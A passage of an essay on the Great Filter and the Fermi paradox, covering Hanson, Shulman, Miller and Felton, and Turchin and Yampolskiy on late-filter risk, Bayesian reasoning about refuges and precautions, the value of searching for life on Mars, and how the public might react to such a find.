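Someone then asked why an ideal agent would rate possibilities it couldn't affect as good or bad, apart from their implications for policy. Dai conceded that this question should have come first. Dai wrote that if we don't know what purpose dividing news into good and bad serves, the post's claim might reflect confusion about what "bad news" means. Hanson's answer, to ask what the news should lead people to do, is the most useful one available.

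### The case for more caution

Hanson wrote in 1998 that the more of the filter remains ahead of us, the more carefully humanity should try to avoid disasters. He suggested protecting ecosystems even if doing so substantially slowed economic growth, and being especially cautious about physics experiments that might destroy the world. He also wanted more projects like Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, because some people might survive a catastrophe inside such a habitat.

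In *Beware future filters*, a post from November 2010, he showed that even a small part of the filter would be alarming if it lay ahead. None of the more than 10²⁰ old stars we can see has produced a visible civilisation. If a tenth of those 20 orders of magnitude is still to come, our chance of producing one is below 1 per cent. (This tenth is a share of the filter's size, whereas the 10 per cent in the earlier example is a credence that the whole filter is ahead.)

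Hanson compared this with other ways of estimating the risk. He thought most models of particular dangers were little more than vague intuitions. Extrapolating from smaller wars and pandemics is more solid, but it gives low odds that everyone dies. His main reasons for worry were therefore the filter itself and reasoning about our own existence, which raises the estimate of how much of the filter lies ahead. He admitted some tension, since it is hard to say what could go so badly wrong in the future when nothing similar has gone wrong on a smaller scale.

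He still thought that almost all of the filter was probably behind us, "perhaps at the origin of life". Microbes that arose independently on Mars would rule out that step, so they should worry him more than someone who suspects the filter lies at the evolution of complex cells.

Hanson wanted more and better refuges, and an end to broadcasting to aliens. But in *Two Types of Future Filters* he argued that a disaster that spared enough life might only delay an expanding civilisation, because Earth may stay habitable for another 1.5 billion years and big brains and something like humans could evolve again. He therefore became about as worried about a world government that prevents disasters but also forbids expansion for as long as life lasts. He didn't know whether more or less world government would help.

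If he is right about recovery, the silence provides no evidence about some of the disasters people most want to avoid. A pandemic that killed every human but spared other mammals would not be a filter, so a fossil on Mars would give us no reason to think such a pandemic more likely.

### A danger that nobody has escaped

In a lecture summarised in *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020), James Miller compared humanity to someone about to climb a mountain who believes that everyone who tried before has died. That belief could be a reason to prepare more carefully, or to think preparation is useless. The EA Forum's page on the Great Filter mentions both responses, and adds that it would be surprising if evidence for a late filter left our priorities unchanged.

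Carl Shulman made the pessimistic case in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), using a story from decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had always planned to meet him. If nearly all civilisations like ours fail, then hardly any adopt a strategy that works. Our adopting a strategy is therefore strong evidence that it will fail, unless we are very unusual in having thought of it. Knowing about the Great Filter does not make us unusual enough, since many others would have known about it too.

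Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes’ rule, and existential risk management*, conclude from this that we should put less trust in cheap and promising strategies, because other civilisations are most likely to have tried them. Turchin and Yampolskiy quote the relevant passages in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*.

Suppose a thousand civilisations reached our stage, each had a 1 per cent chance of building a certain kind of refuge, and none expanded. If such refuges always worked, the chance that none would have expanded is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Someone who had given the refuges an even chance of working should lower that to about 0.004 per cent. If each civilisation had only a one-in-a-million chance of building one, the fact that none expanded would be hardly any evidence that the refuges don't work.

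Miller and Felton therefore recommend looking for knowledge that earlier civilisations could not have had, perhaps because the universe had not yet expanded enough to reveal it. They also suggest that astronomers look for planets destroyed by physics experiments. Finally, they say the silence should make us slightly more willing to try to build a self-improving AI, because a failed attempt elsewhere could have produced an AI that expanded visibly, and we see none. This last recommendation is poor, because if the filter is behind us, there may have been nobody to try building such an AI.

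Turchin and Yampolskiy consider choosing at random, for instance by letting a quantum device decide which technologies to give up. They calculate that if 100 civilisations have already perished, seven random yes-or-no choices would give us at best about a 1 per cent chance of survival. Any strategy that worked much more often would have left survivors for us to see. They describe this as a last resort that makes sense only if we are sure of a late filter.

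Making random choices would probably do harm at present. If the probability of a filter ahead is 16.7 per cent, and random choices give us a 1 per cent chance of escaping it, they add at most 0.17 percentage points to our chance of spreading through space. That gain would disappear if random choices lowered our chance of spreading by 0.2 points in the case where the filter is behind us.

Ordinary precautions face a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a safety programme would raise our chance of spreading by one percentage point if the filter is behind us, and by almost nothing if it is ahead. The expected gain is 0.9 points before we find microbes on Mars and 0.83 points afterwards, so by this measure the discovery makes the programme slightly less valuable.

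Dai defended spending on late risks by arguing that people like us are more numerous in universes with late filters, so more of them would benefit. This argument works only if precautions can achieve something in those universes. They might, because the silence is evidence that civilisations don't visibly expand, but not that a strategy for living around the Sun for a million years would fail. Even postponing an unavoidable disaster by a century would give billions of people lives they wouldn't otherwise have had, which is the reason for choosing the late toss in Dai's first thought experiment.

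### Why Bostrom would still explore Mars

Bostrom did not want the missions cancelled. If Mars ever had life, he wrote, "we might as well find out about it", because the answer would tell us something about the risks we face. He also thought the greatest benefit of searching for signals might be that it gets people thinking about such questions. Academics tend to avoid subjects that attract cranks, but the use of large telescopes makes this one respectable.

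Information also has practical value when it could change a decision. Suppose a government is considering a precaution that costs £120 million and would bring £1 billion of benefits if the filter is ahead, but none otherwise. If its credence that the filter is ahead is 10 per cent, the expected benefit is £100 million, so the government declines. Discovering an independent origin of life on Mars would raise the expected benefit to £167 million, and the government would go ahead, with an expected net gain of £47 million. In the earlier example, a search had a 12 per cent chance of making this discovery, so the search is worth about £5.6 million for this decision.

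If the precaution cost £50 million or £200 million instead, the government would make the same choice whatever the probe found, so the search would be worth nothing to it. Mars is therefore a good place to look if large decisions are finely balanced. Otherwise, the case for going there is mainly scientific. Research on how improbable complex cells and intelligence are could be worth more, because that largely determines how alarmed we should be by a Martian microbe.

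### How far priorities should move

Raising the probability of a filter ahead from 10 to 16.7 per cent changes the odds from 1:9 to 1:5, a factor of 1.8. The total chance of disaster rises by a smaller factor, from 27.5 to 29.2 per cent in the earlier example. A government that spent on disaster prevention in proportion to that chance would raise its budget from £100 million to £106 million.

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for particular dangers give a sense of what direct evidence could do. In *The Precipice* (2020), as New Space Economy (2026) reports, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six. For single risks, Ord's figures are one in ten for AI, one in 30 for engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. (One in six is also 16.7 per cent, but this is a coincidence. The credence in a filter ahead has no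 time limit and includes outcomes in which nobody dies.)

Suppose a laboratory result were five times as likely in a world heading for an engineered pandemic as in one that wasn't. Someone who accepted Ord's figure of 3.3 per cent for that risk should raise their estimate to about 15 per cent. They would also know how to respond, for example by tightening controls on a technique or stockpiling a vaccine. Finding microbes on Mars would not show them which danger to work on.

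The Great Filter and an unfriendly AI that spreads through space cannot both be our fate, so evidence for both need not be twice as bad as evidence for one. In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller describes models in which convincing evidence for both should possibly leave us more hopeful than evidence for only one. This can happen if the conflict makes us distrust the evidence, but not in every case. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 10 per cent to the filter, 20 per cent to such an AI and 70 per cent to neither. Evidence that favours the filter over each of the other outcomes by a factor of five raises the combined risk from 30 to 50 per cent, and equally strong, independent evidence for the AI then raises it to 68 per cent.

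### How people expect to react

Bostrom predicted that most people reading about a complex fossil on Mars would be thrilled because they would not understand what it implied. Others have expected fear. *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (Kwon et al., 2018) cites a 1953 panel that warned of mass hysteria and a more recent national poll in which 25 per cent of American respondents thought people would panic. That figure measures what people expect of others, which may be a poor guide to how they would react themselves.

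Most speculation has also been about intelligent aliens, although we are more likely to find microbes in our solar system. Experts disagree about how much finding microbes would affect people. Kwon and colleagues cite the scientist Ramin Skibba, who thinks that finding even microbial life could be "earth-shattering", while Christof Koch, Guy Consolmagno and Aaron Gronstal expect little social or psychological effect.

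Astronomers disagree about whether such a find would bear on our survival. Wilman and colleagues report that some participants at a symposium on life beyond Earth rejected the idea of the Great Filter because the search for other civilisations has barely begun. Wilman and colleagues think this objection doesn't refute the idea. If scientists announced that they had found microbes on Mars, the public would probably hear both views, and few people would have any reason to change their plans.
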